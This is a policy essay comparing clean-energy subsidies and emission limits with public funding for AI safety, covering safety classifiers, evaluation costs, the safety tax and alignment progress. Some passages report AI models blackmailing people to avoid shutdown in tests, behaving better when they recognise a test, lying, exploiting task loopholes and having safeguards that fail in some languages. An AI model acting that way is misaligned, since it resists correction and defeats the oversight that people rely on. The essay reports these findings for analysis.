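Stechemesser and colleagues found no large drop in emissions that followed subsidies alone in rich countries' electricity sectors. Every combination of policies that preceded a large drop there included some form of pricing, such as a carbon tax or a cut in fossil fuel subsidies. British power plants' emissions, for example, dropped sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price in 2013. Many people credit that price, but Britain was also subsidizing renewable power, tightening air pollution standards and announcing the end of coal power.

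The results differ elsewhere:

- In transport in rich countries, the most common success was a subsidy combined with pricing, at 33% of cases.
- Subsidies did slightly better than other policies in rich countries' buildings, both alone and in combination.
- In the electricity sectors of developing countries, subsidies alone accounted for 67% of the successes and pricing for none. This is probably two cases out of three, judging by the percentages and the fact that the algorithm found only ten electricity drops worldwide. Carbon prices there were also sometimes too low to matter, according to the OECD's *What works* (2025).

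Taxation was the only type of policy that worked about as well or better alone than in combination in every sector. In the buildings sector, a ban or phase-out came with an average emissions drop of 32% as part of a mix, but only 13% alone.

The study can't separate the effects of policies used in combination, and it covers few developing countries. Some of the 63 matches in timing could also be coincidences. If 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, each sector in each country would have one or two policies within two years of almost any date. Subsidies rarely appear alone among the successes, but this may be partly because rich countries rarely use them alone.

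A bigger problem for judging clean-energy subsidies is that the algorithm detects only sudden drops in emissions, of at least 4.5 to 13% depending on the case, so it would miss a country that gradually burns less coal as solar panels get cheaper. It also compares countries with each other. If German subsidies make solar panels cheaper everywhere, emissions fall in the control group too, and the effect largely disappears from the comparison. The study is decent evidence that subsidies alone seldom cause a large, sudden cut in the rich countries that pay them, but poor evidence of how decades of subsidies affected global emissions.

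### How much credit wind and solar deserve

The IEA's figures support the view that wind and solar are the main reason emissions are lower than they would have been. The agency estimates that five clean technologies installed since 2019 avoided about 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, equal to about 8% of energy-related emissions. Solar power accounts for 1.5 billion tonnes and wind for 1.1 billion, while nuclear power, electric cars and heat pumps account for the rest.

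But that ranking covers only those five technologies, so it leaves out gas. American coal generation has fallen by 1,279 TWh since 2007, while wind and solar generation has grown by 818 TWh. Even if all the new wind and solar power had replaced coal, it would account for only 64% of the decline. Gas replaced much of the rest, but power companies can switch back to coal when gas prices rise. They did so in 2025, and power-sector emissions rose by 3.1% even though solar generation grew by 28%. The United States has no national cap on emissions that would have prevented this increase.

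China's emissions fell by about 0.5% in 2025. The IEA attributes this partly to clean electricity and partly to slower growth in electricity demand and a slump in cement and steel production. In the EU, power-sector emissions have halved since 2007, compared with a 30% cut in America. But the EU has capped emissions from power plants since 2005 through a system of tradable permits, so its record isn't evidence of what cheap clean energy achieves without limits.

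Wind and solar have probably done more than anything else to make the world's electricity cleaner than it would otherwise have been, at least since 2019. Low prices may not have achieved this alone, because governments also used mandates, carbon prices and caps to get wind and solar farms built. Nobody has a good estimate of how much would have been built without these policies.

Cheap clean energy has partly substituted for emission limits in the sense that it has slowed the growth of emissions in sectors where a cheap alternative exists. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. There is much less evidence that subsidies have delivered some of the absolute cuts that a binding cap would have guaranteed. The better examples include Pakistan's gas and about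 a tenth of China's new clean power in 2025. A similar success in AI would make the technology less dangerous than it would have been without the funding, but the danger could still grow every year if AI capabilities advanced faster than the protection.

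## How cheap clean energy made emission limits easier to pass

Cheap clean energy has slowed the growth of emissions. Several political scientists argue that governments also find it easier to pass emission limits after they have subsidized clean energy. If they are right, public money for AI safety could make limits on frontier AI easier to pass, even if it could never replace them.

### Why subsidies might come first

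Jonas Meckling of UC Berkeley and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* in 2015 that clean-energy subsidies can make emission limits easier to pass. The paper's phrase for this is "Carrots buy sticks," according to Grist's *Want a global carbon price*. A carbon tax or an emission cap imposes costs on a few well-organized companies, while each member of the public gets only a small share of the benefit, so the companies fight harder than the public does. Subsidies can change this by creating solar and wind companies, with their own employees and lobbyists, that profit when coal gets more expensive.

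Subsidies also lower the cost of obeying a limit. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) reports that German solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour in 2000, while large solar farms later cost about €70. (The paper prints €7, which must be a slip for 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.) Suppose coal power costs €50 and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Switching to solar would then have cost €450 per tonne avoided at the old price and €20 at the new one.

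Gawel, Strunz and Lehmann (2014) describe the EU's emissions cap as the result of bargaining between regulators and emitters, in which the emitters' cost of cutting emissions is the crucial variable. When cheap clean energy lowers that cost, regulators can ask for a stricter cap.

Under a fixed cap, a subsidy may not cut emissions at all. Each of the EU's tradable permits allows one tonne of emissions. If a new German solar farm lets a coal plant burn less, the plant can sell its spare permits to a factory elsewhere, and total emissions stay the same. Economists call this the waterbed effect. *Starting low, reaching high* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, 2020) notes that there is no conclusive evidence on its size. To the extent that the effect exists, subsidies cut total emissions only if governments respond by lowering the cap or cancelling permits.

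Finally, a working product shows that people can live with a limit. Schmidt and Sewerin (2017), in *Technology as a driver of climate and energy politics*, think that better and cheaper technology was a decisive factor in the success of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Governments had previously negotiated over how to share a burden, so each had a reason to promise little. By 2015, many saw a chance to build new industries. But the agreement also replaced negotiated national targets with pledges that each government sets for itself, so it is a better example of growing ambition than of binding limits becoming easier to pass. Schmidt and Sewerin also say that systematic evidence that technology affects politics is largely lacking.

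*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle et al., 2018), a theoretical paper, adds two more obstacles to strict limits. Governments may lack the expertise to run them, and they may fear that other countries will free-ride. Removing one obstacle lets a government tighten a limit only until it meets the next. For example, a subsidy that makes solar power cheap doesn't help a government measure its factories' emissions.

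### German solar power and the European cap

*Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) names California and the EU as leaders that followed this sequence. The European case is easier to follow because a few numbers show how strict the cap is. Most of the history in this table comes from Leipprand and colleagues and Pahle and colleagues. The 2023 figures are from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2023), and the information on the 2026 proposal is from Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026).

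| Year | Support for renewable energy | EU emissions cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Germany guarantees solar producers a high fixed price | None |
| 2005 | German support continues | Trading starts, with separate national caps and almost all permits free |
| 2009 | EU countries accept binding national targets | Reform creates a single cap, falling by 1.74% a year from 2013 |
| 2013 | The surcharge on German electricity bills jumps from €35.9 to €52.7 per megawatt-hour | EU postpones the sale of 900 million permits because there are too many |
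| 2018 | EU raises its overall target but drops the binding national ones | Annual cut rises to 2.2% from 2021 |
| 2023 | | Annual cut rises to 4.3% from 2024 and 4.4% from 2028 |
| 2026 | | Commission proposes 3.7% for 2031–2035 and 1.7% for 2036–2040 |

The percentages are shares of a fixed starting amount, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year. Eliminating that amount would take 57 years at 1.74% a year and 23 years at 4.4%.

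The subsidies clearly came before the strict caps, but how much they contributed is harder to determine. Leipprand and colleagues interviewed 19 officials and other experts, 11 of them German, and checked their accounts against documents. They conclude that cheaper renewables reduced resistance to the cap, particularly among electricity companies. Subsidies had given these companies a way to make money from renewables, while the cap made their coal plants less attractive. Many now support strict carbon pricing.

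The alliance that Meckling's group predicted took much longer to form. Renewable energy companies and environmental groups didn't support emissions trading at first, because they saw it as a threat to their subsidies. Seven of the people interviewed described a strong rivalry between the two camps. Around 2014, Britain and some industry lobbies tried to trade a strong emissions target for the end of the EU's renewables target. The renewables industry eventually came to support emissions trading after realizing that a high carbon price makes fossil power more expensive and so reduces the subsidy that solar and wind need. By then, many of the German solar manufacturers that the subsidies were meant to build up had declined steeply.

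Much of the cap's success also had little to do with solar power. The EU gave heavy industry free permits, and industry lobbyists then concentrated on asking for more of them instead of fighting the whole system. Poorer member states got compensation. The early cap was loose enough to keep permits cheap, which discredited the more alarming predictions about its cost. It also gave officials time to learn how to measure emissions and run a market. So starting with a weak limit helped make emission limits easier to pass, which the theory expects subsidies to do.

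The 2026 proposal would slow the cap's decline and let companies keep free permits for longer. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) attributes the proposal to industrial lobbying, and in November Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported that the EU was weakening the reform. The annual cut proposed for the late 2030s is slightly smaller than the one adopted in 2009, although the cap would be far lower by then. Cheap solar power didn't prevent the proposal, likely in part because it helps electricity companies much more than makers of steel or cement, for whom clean production is still expensive. Subsidies seem to make limits easier to pass in one sector at a time.

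### When subsidies create opposition

In several European countries, the guaranteed price for solar power stayed high while panels got cheaper. Investors made very large profits and customers' bills rose sharply, and then the financial crisis hit. Spain ran into trouble first, around 2007 and 2008, followed by the Czech Republic, Italy and Bulgaria. Governments sharply cut or suspended the subsidies, and in some cases reduced the income of solar farms already running. The renewables industry lost many of the jobs that were supposed to give it political influence.

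The Czech government had not exempted energy-intensive factories from the cost of its subsidies, and their owners lobbied hard against the policy. By 2016 Germany had at least partly exempted more than 2,100 companies, which together used about a quarter of the country's electricity. This kept the factories from fighting the subsidies, but everyone else had to pay more.

Seven people told Leipprand and colleagues that these expensive experiences also made governments less willing to accept stricter EU rules on renewable energy. An expensive subsidy can therefore build a coalition against stricter policy as well as one for it.

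Even a successful subsidy may produce companies that mainly want more subsidies. *The decarbonization bargain* finds that a growing number of carbon-intensive industries that could become clean have joined green groups to demand more public climate spending. That weakens the fossil fuel lobby, but a company can want public money for a cleaner factory without wanting a tighter limit on emissions.

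### Testing the order of policies across countries

Meckling's group found that 54 countries, states and other bodies had adopted carbon pricing before 2013, and nearly two-thirds of them had first guaranteed prices for renewable power or required a minimum share of it. This fits the theory, but more than a third adopted carbon pricing without doing either first. To judge the figure, one would also need to know how many places supported renewables but never priced carbon.

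Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, made that comparison for the G20 and other large emitters. They divided climate policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations and carbon pricing, and the economy into six categories, then counted how many of the 48 combinations each country had tried. Countries had tried an average of 29.5 when they adopted a carbon price, while countries that never adopted one had tried an average of 19.7 by 2015, the average year of adoption. In 12 of the 15 countries with a carbon price, it tended to come after every other type of policy. Countries with more policies also tended to start with a higher price, though this result is less robust.

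There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers:

- Five of the 15 countries adopted carbon pricing through the same EU decision in 2003, so they are hardly independent cases.
- The data leave out some of the earliest adopters, including Norway, Sweden and Finland, which are the countries most likely to break the pattern.
- A government that already plans a carbon price may pass other policies to prepare for it. The plan would then explain the earlier policies, instead of the other way round.
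- The link between the number of policies and carbon pricing gets weaker when Linsenmeier and colleagues control for other differences between countries, and they don't claim that it is necessarily causal.

For AI, a more important detail is that countries adopted regulations, such as efficiency standards for buildings and appliances, among their first policies, along with subsidies. The study shows that carbon pricing usually comes late, but not that limits in general do. Many governments subsidized clean technology and regulated dirty technology at about the same time.

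*Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the American economy to compare a strategy that starts with subsidies and one that starts with penalties, both reaching the same long-term emissions. In the model, the subsidy-first strategy later needed penalties similar in size to those in the penalty-first strategy. Meckling, a proponent of the theory that subsidies make limits easier to pass, is a co-author. Subsidies can still make a strict limit easier to pass, but the result counts against the hope that they will make a milder one sufficient.

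### Would a safety industry push for AI limits?

A solar company gains from almost any limit on coal. Companies that sell AI safety services have more mixed interests. An evaluation company gains if the law requires testing but loses customers if the law stops developers from training new models. Its customers are also the companies that the law would restrict, whereas solar companies didn't depend on sales to coal companies. Makers of defensive technology may have even less reason to lobby for limits. A builder of sea walls doesn't profit from lower emissions, and a cybersecurity company similarly does more business when AI makes attacks more common.

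California provided a small test of whether companies that stand to profit from AI limits help pass those limits, as such companies are supposed to do in climate politics. SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. One of its sponsors was affiliated with a nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, who had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI security tools. Critics objected that Gray Swan might profit from the audits. The connection embarrassed the bill's supporters, and Hendrycks gave up his stake.

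SB 53, which became law in 2025, does not require outside audits, and its official sponsors were advocacy organizations. An auditing industry as influential as Germany's wind companies would presumably have fought to keep the audits. Still, two bills in one state are weak evidence, and companies can lobby without sponsoring a bill.

Pressure for limits may come from people with no commercial interest in them. Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, reports that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of investment in American data centres. More than a dozen states have considered moratoria on building them. The article also predicts that mass job losses would lead voters to reward candidates who run against AI. This opposition arose without government subsidies, but people who object to a data centre or fear for their jobs won't necessarily support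 the rules that would prevent a catastrophe.

### Cheaper testing and the first AI rules

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Several developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, so legislators could see that the publication requirement was workable. Working solar panels made emission cuts look possible in a similar way, except that the developers published their frameworks without a public subsidy.

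There is less reason to credit cheaper testing. SB 53 asks for much less than SB 1047 did, which explains why it passed at least as well as any fall in costs would. Telling the two explanations apart would take figures on what compliance would have cost developers in each year. (It is a separate question whether testing has become cheaper at all.)

In the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the supply of evaluators affects the strictness of the rules more directly. Companies can sign the code, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluations of the most capable models, with some exceptions, including one for companies that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Every evaluator that public money helps to train therefore makes that exception a little harder to use. This gives governments a good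 reason to fund evaluators now, though it doesn't show that cheap testing made the code acceptable in the first place.

Safety work can also become an argument against limits. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that AI companies work voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. The proposal resembles the trade that Britain and the industry lobbies attempted in 2014, when they offered to accept one climate policy to get rid of another. But OpenAI offered cooperation rather than research funding, so this is not direct evidence that safety spending prevents regulation.

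Time may be the biggest problem with copying the climate sequence. Countries in Linsenmeier and colleagues' sample took about 5 to 18 years on average to move from other policies to carbon pricing. The EU's permit price didn't rise substantially until 2018, 18 years after Germany introduced its guaranteed price for solar power. Resources points out that the greatest climate risks are decades away, while some AI experts describe catastrophes that could happen within several years. A government that takes those experts seriously can't wait for a safety industry to develop and lobby for limits. It could instead copy another part of Europe's experience by passing a loose limit early, learning how to enforce it and tightening it later.

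## Whether AI safety gets cheaper the way solar power did

Subsidies for solar panels could be temporary because the panels kept getting cheaper. Governments would have to subsidize AI safety indefinitely unless its cost fell in a similar way. If it did, they could pay for the expensive early years and then let companies adopt it for their own reasons.

Once solar power was cheap, the market drove much of its spread. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, an organization that builds tools for testing AI systems, thinks the same could happen with AI oversight, meaning testing and monitoring. Developers want to know whether their systems behave as intended, and customers want reassurance. Once testing is cheap, these motives and the fear of lawsuits should make it standard practice.

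Testing isn't cheap yet, particularly for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. METR, a nonprofit that measures what agents can do, often spends months of staff time on a single set of tests. It has people attempt the same tasks for comparison, runs many trials, and reads the results to find out why an agent failed. Transluce's tool Docent speeds up this kind of analysis. Steinhardt reports that costs have fallen and quality has risen as more people have used it on more problems, and likens this to Wright's law.

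That is a developer's impression of its own product. Calculating a learning rate would require figures for unit cost and cumulative output. The comparison with early solar power works better for demand. Most customers want tests for problems such as offensive language, factual errors and legal compliance, and few want tests for deception during long tasks yet. A government that bought deception tests now would be doing roughly what Germany did for solar panels.

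Steinhardt's other example is pasteurized milk. Subsidized milk depots showed that people would buy it, and commercial investment then brought the cost down. But governments eventually made pasteurization mandatory, so the example supports using subsidies to prepare for limits more than to replace them.

### A safeguard that became 24 times cheaper

The best cost figures come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which uses additional AI systems called classifiers to check conversations and block dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version added 23.7% to the computing cost of running a model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. About a year later, a new version added about 1% to the computing cost and refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic also found that the new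 version was harder to defeat.

The engineers began by replacing separate checks on the user's messages and the model's answers with one check that reads both together. This caught more attacks but raised computing costs by 50%. They then added a cheap check that reads every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the expensive check. For example, if running the expensive check on every conversation would add 30% to costs, running it on 2 in 100 would add 0.6%. Finally, they made the cheap check almost free by reusing calculations that the model already performs when it writes an answer.

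At the solar industry's 20% learning rate, a 24-fold fall in cost takes about 14 doublings of cumulative output, or a 19,000-fold increase. Anthropic cut the extra cost of its classifiers by that much with one redesign. This difference isn't a reason to dismiss the comparison, because solar power also owed most of its savings to research and development. But one redesign isn't enough to establish a trend, and only about one percentage point of extra cost remains to be saved. The redesign also suggests that a government would do better to fund research on classifiers than to guarantee purchases of them, because a developer that already uses classifiers has a strong incentive to switch to a cheaper version.

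The 1% figure is a calculation for one Claude model, while the refusal rate comes from a month of use on another. The figures also leave out the cost of the research and of more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system. These classifiers mainly help against misuse and don't improve a model's aims.

### What safety training costs

Alignment training changes the model itself, so it can make the model less capable. This loss is one form of the safety tax, the extra cost or lost performance of making an AI system safe. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as a model's score on tests of general ability before safety training minus its score afterwards.

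They measured it on several small open-weight models and tried a method for reducing it. These are their results, in percent, for a model called Qwen2.5-7B after two stages of safety training:

| Test | Before safety training | Standard safety training | With their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
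| Broad knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

Sun and colleagues use a few hundred ordinary tasks to estimate which adjustments to the parameters would affect general skills, then remove that part from each adjustment that safety training makes:

g′ = g − Σ (g · uⱼ) uⱼ

Here g is the adjustment that safety training would make, and the uⱼ are the directions in which general skills are most sensitive, each of length one and at right angles to the others. In a model with only two parameters, if g is (3, 4) and the sensitive direction is (1, 0), the method removes only the part of the adjustment that would have disturbed the skill, leaving (0, 4).

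The method almost eliminated the 12-point loss in following instructions, though the model lost slightly more of its broad knowledge. In a timing test with a single stage of training, it took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49. Developers can therefore avoid some loss of ability by using more computing time once, during training. This is usually worthwhile, since users would notice the lost ability every day.

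Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to influence models much earlier. They trained several models from scratch. For some, about 1% of the training text was artificial documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. They tested the models on thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. With the artificial documents, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%.

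After further standard training, the models given the extra documents averaged 2 to 4 percentage points below the ordinary model's 49% across seven tests of ability. The loss was at the lower end of that range when Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of training, which also took a tenth as many documents. But on a test of everyday physical reasoning, one version's score fell from 66% to 55%. They couldn't afford to repeat the training, so some of these differences may be chance. Their models were also far behind the frontier, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

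A low safety tax can also mean that the safeguards aren't working. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four models with versions of the same models that had lost most of their safety behaviour. Each pair answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, in six languages, and another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. Qwen3 seemed to lose little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safeguards often failed to activate there.

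### Safety has no kilowatt-hour

An experience curve tracks the cost of a unit that stays comparable over time, such as a kilowatt-hour, which does the same job today as it did in 1980. The units we could count in AI safety, such as tests that evaluators run or conversations that classifiers check, may not stay comparable, because a test that was demanding for a 2023 model may reveal very little about a 2026 model. The cost of finding out whether the latest model is dangerous may therefore rise even if the cost per test falls.

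Software also weakens the link between production and learning. A solar manufacturer has to make every panel, so its engineers get constant practice. A developer can copy a finished classifier at almost no cost and run it on a billion conversations, which may reveal its mistakes but gives nobody practice at building classifiers. People do have to keep building new tests and training methods, but they build small numbers of them, not millions.

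Some safety work could still get cheaper. Under Malhotra and Schmidt's typology, costs should fall faster with experience for technologies that are simple and need little customization, so the expected rate differs between kinds of safety work.

Classifiers are the safety technology most like solar panels. The original kind took only text as input, so a developer could replace one without retraining the main model. Anthropic later made its classifier cheaper by connecting it to the model's internal calculations, so part of it must be fitted to each new model. Unlike the savings in wind turbines, this one came from giving up some standardization.

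Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers found they could cut the computing cost of one large collection of multiple-choice tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, because most of the questions had added little information. Those tests are the same for every model. For tests of agents, the best comparable saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each task takes many steps and the result depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. In one comparison, the most expensive setup cost 33 times as much as the cheapest for identical tasks.

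Interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, looks more like nuclear power than solar power. The parts of a model depend heavily on each other, and every newly trained model has different parameters, so researchers may have to repeat much of their work. Still, this complicated research can produce simple products, such as the nearly free check in Anthropic's new classifier.

Alignment training adjusts the same parameters that hold a model's general skills, so it isn't like putting a better battery in a phone. Sun and colleagues therefore needed a way to separate alignment from those skills. The effects of alignment training also vary between languages. By this typology, alignment should be one of the slowest kinds of safety work to get cheaper.

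However, AI researchers can test an idea much faster than nuclear engineers can. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, describes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) how the company's models improved between releases in May, September and November 2025. Few nuclear engineers see three new designs in a career. Leike also found that simple measures, such as adding some training examples and practice tasks, worked very well and kept working in later models. If methods keep carrying over to new models, alignment will need less customization than the typology suggests.

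### Vaccines and reading lessons

Sandberg's three conditions for a successful technological fix come from a 2008 article in *Nature* by Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes their main contrast, between vaccination and teaching children to read. A vaccine contains almost everything needed to prevent a disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Teaching children to read depends on much more than the method, and a century of research has produced no method that clearly works better than the others.

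This table applies their rules to AI. The ratings for AI are rough judgements.

| | Acts directly on the problem | People agree on how to measure success | Research improves an existing technical core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Reading instruction | No | No | No |
| Classifiers | For misuse, but hardly for loss of control | Mostly | Yes |
| Evaluations | No, they only detect it | For fixed tests, less so for agents | Yes for fixed tests, partly for agents |
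| Interpretability | Not by itself | Not yet | Partly |
| Alignment training | Yes | Disputed | Yes for current models, unclear for much more capable ones |

Alignment has improved most in measurement. In an automated audit, one AI system acts out a scenario and tries to get the model to misbehave, for example by threatening it with shutdown, and another AI system scores the result. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that such audits turn alignment into something like an engineering target, and that competition to release models has pushed companies to build better auditing tools. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. However, when Anthropic removed some training data that had made one model especially good at recognizing tests, that model misbehaved less as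 well. Leike therefore thinks test recognition explains little of the measured progress, at least for Anthropic's models.

*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz) shows that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without an existing technical core or a theory of why it worked. The paper suggests using the rules to screen technologies. Experts rate a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula combines the ratings so that a zero on any rule makes the total zero. One such formula multiplies the ratings, so a technology rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 scores only 0.16. Because one low rating can nearly rule out a technology, such a screen might well have rejected Volta's battery.

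Sarewitz and Nelson don't object to funding research that fails their rules. They want governments to describe it honestly, as basic research that may bring benefits only in the long term and has a significant chance of failure. That description seems to fit interpretability and the alignment of systems much more capable than today's. Both deserve funding, but a government shouldn't drop a limit because it expects either to succeed by a certain date.

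### A safety tax that rises before it falls

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has a more general measure of the cost of safety, which he calls the required safety tax. For each level of a technology's capability, it is the amount people must have invested in safety to keep the technology acceptably safe, divided by the amount they have invested in capability.

Some problems stop requiring more work once somebody finds a solution. Builders who learned to use fire-resistant materials could use them in much larger buildings too. Other problems, such as computer security, require more and more work because every advance creates new weaknesses. Many problems are a mixture, with a solution that leaves a small permanent overhead. For example, error-correcting codes repair damaged signals but make every transmission slightly longer.

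For a mixed problem, the required tax may rise to a peak and then fall. Here is one such curve with invented numbers:

| Total invested in capability | Safety investment required | Required tax | Safety investment at a constant 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.01 billion | 1% | $0.1 billion |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 5% | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $30 billion | 30% | $10 billion |
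| $1,000 billion | $100 billion | 10% | $100 billion |
| $10,000 billion | $500 billion | 5% | $1,000 billion |

A company that always puts 10% into safety spends enough at the beginning and at the end but falls $20 billion short in the middle. The required safety spending also rises suddenly to its peak, growing sixtyfold while investment in capability grows tenfold, from $10 billion to $100 billion.

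Solar power followed a different pattern, with the subsidy per panel highest at the start and falling from then on. A government that looked only at the first two rows would conclude that safety was cheap, and one that looked only at the last three would see it getting cheaper, as solar panels did, so neither would be prepared for the peak. Cotton-Barratt expects AI's peak to come when systems are mildly to moderately more capable than humans, but says we may have little idea how hard the problem is, so the real peak could be much lower than 30% or many times higher.

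Governments could close the $20 billion gap by paying for the missing safety work or by holding back capability until safety catches up. Paying works only if researchers can turn the money into safety fast enough. Cotton-Barratt points out that some safety work may have to wait until systems reach a certain level of capability, and some may take time to think through. Funding that work ten years early wouldn't help, and at the peak the researchers would need time as well as money. A temporary limit would give them that time, which a subsidy can't.

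### AI gets cheaper while testing gets more expensive

Safety also has to keep up with the falling price of AI. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), they report that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year, 18 times faster than the price of lithium batteries. The cost of scoring 75% on PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), puts the overall fall at about 47% per quarter.

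*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year. Suppose the computing for a dangerous task costs $1 million today. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. If it fell 5-fold a year, it would be $200,000 and then $40,000. At either rate, many organizations will soon be able to afford a capability that only a few can afford now.

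Thorough testing is getting more expensive. Recent models do better the longer they work on a problem, so finding out what the best model can do means paying for a lot of computing. Cottier (2025) estimates in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that this could cost millions of dollars a year. If nobody pays, governments may not learn about a new capability until it is already cheap to use.

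One well-known comparison of agents cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 per run, and covered nine models and nine sets of tasks. But agents are unreliable, so measuring how consistently they succeed takes repeated runs. One agent succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single attempt, but on only 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating the whole comparison eight times would cost about $320,000.

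For a company that spends $50 million or more to train a model, these amounts are small. They are a bigger problem for universities, journalists and public institutes, and Hugging Face warns that outside checks will be partial or absent unless somebody subsidizes them. The article also suggests that evaluators publish detailed results in a standard format, which would cost little and save others from paying for the same runs again. A government could easily require this of anyone whose tests it funds.

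Falling AI prices help evaluators too, by making it cheaper to run the AI systems that conduct audits and score results, and to repeat last year's test on a model of last year's ability. Testing the newest model at full strength stays expensive, because evaluators have to pay the price that everyone else avoids by waiting a year. The classifier's 24-fold fall in about a year was faster than 13-fold, but it was one product, and none of these figures gives the price of a constant level of safety. They therefore don't show that capability is getting cheaper 13 times faster than safety, or faster by any other multiple.

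### Whether alignment is keeping up

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, thinks models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. His blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) illustrates this with sketches of his intuitions instead of data. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, safety is rising more slowly than the required level. Models still lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks, and determined attackers can still manipulate them.

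Leike is more hopeful about the same trend. Anthropic's models did much better in automated audits in November 2025 than in May, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time. One type of misbehaviour, which had included blackmailing people to avoid shutdown, fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests and had stayed there when Leike wrote in January 2026. But Leike also said researchers were still working "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models did. Nobody had solved the problem of aligning models whose work people can't follow.

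They disagree mainly about how much of the remaining work AI can do. Leike wants to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and then let it work out how to align more capable systems. Barak thinks current alignment isn't good enough for that. He expects progress to take many rounds of experiments, with AI as a helper, while companies keep using AI for increasingly important tasks.

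If Leike is right, alignment research could get much cheaper. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That saving is useful but far smaller than the fall in solar panel prices, though the tools have presumably become more valuable since. But the tools also make capability research cheaper. If both become ten times cheaper and companies do ten times as much of each, the safety tax stays the same.

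Rinehart borrows another reason to expect improvement from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. People learn to make things safe by trying them and correcting mistakes, and each correction makes the next one easier. This is close to an experience curve for safety. It counts against stopping AI development altogether, because researchers would have fewer systems to learn from. But the argument depends on people surviving their mistakes and noticing them. Rinehart leaves open whether corrections can keep pace with AI capabilities.

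Although Barak is pessimistic about the pace, he doesn't support limits. He considers society's lack of preparation perhaps the best argument for pausing AI development, but doubts that a pause is feasible or that governments would use the time well. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts more weight on effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as writing that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". He thinks the world could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%, but that figure assumes political will for international coordination as well as heavy investment in safety, so it isn't an estimate of what money alone could achieve.

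## Whether safety technology can replace dangerous AI or only accompany it

Making AI safety cheaper can take customers away from dangerous AI only if the safe product does the same job. When solar power costs less than coal power, coal plants lose customers, even those who don't care about the climate, because a kettle works equally well on either. Nobody would switch from coal power to chimney filters, however cheap the filters became, because filters don't generate electricity.

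### How strongly buyers switch

Economists measure how readily buyers switch between two goods with the elasticity of substitution, written ε. The ratio of clean to dirty purchases depends on the ratio of their prices:

Q_clean / Q_dirty = k · (P_dirty / P_clean)^ε

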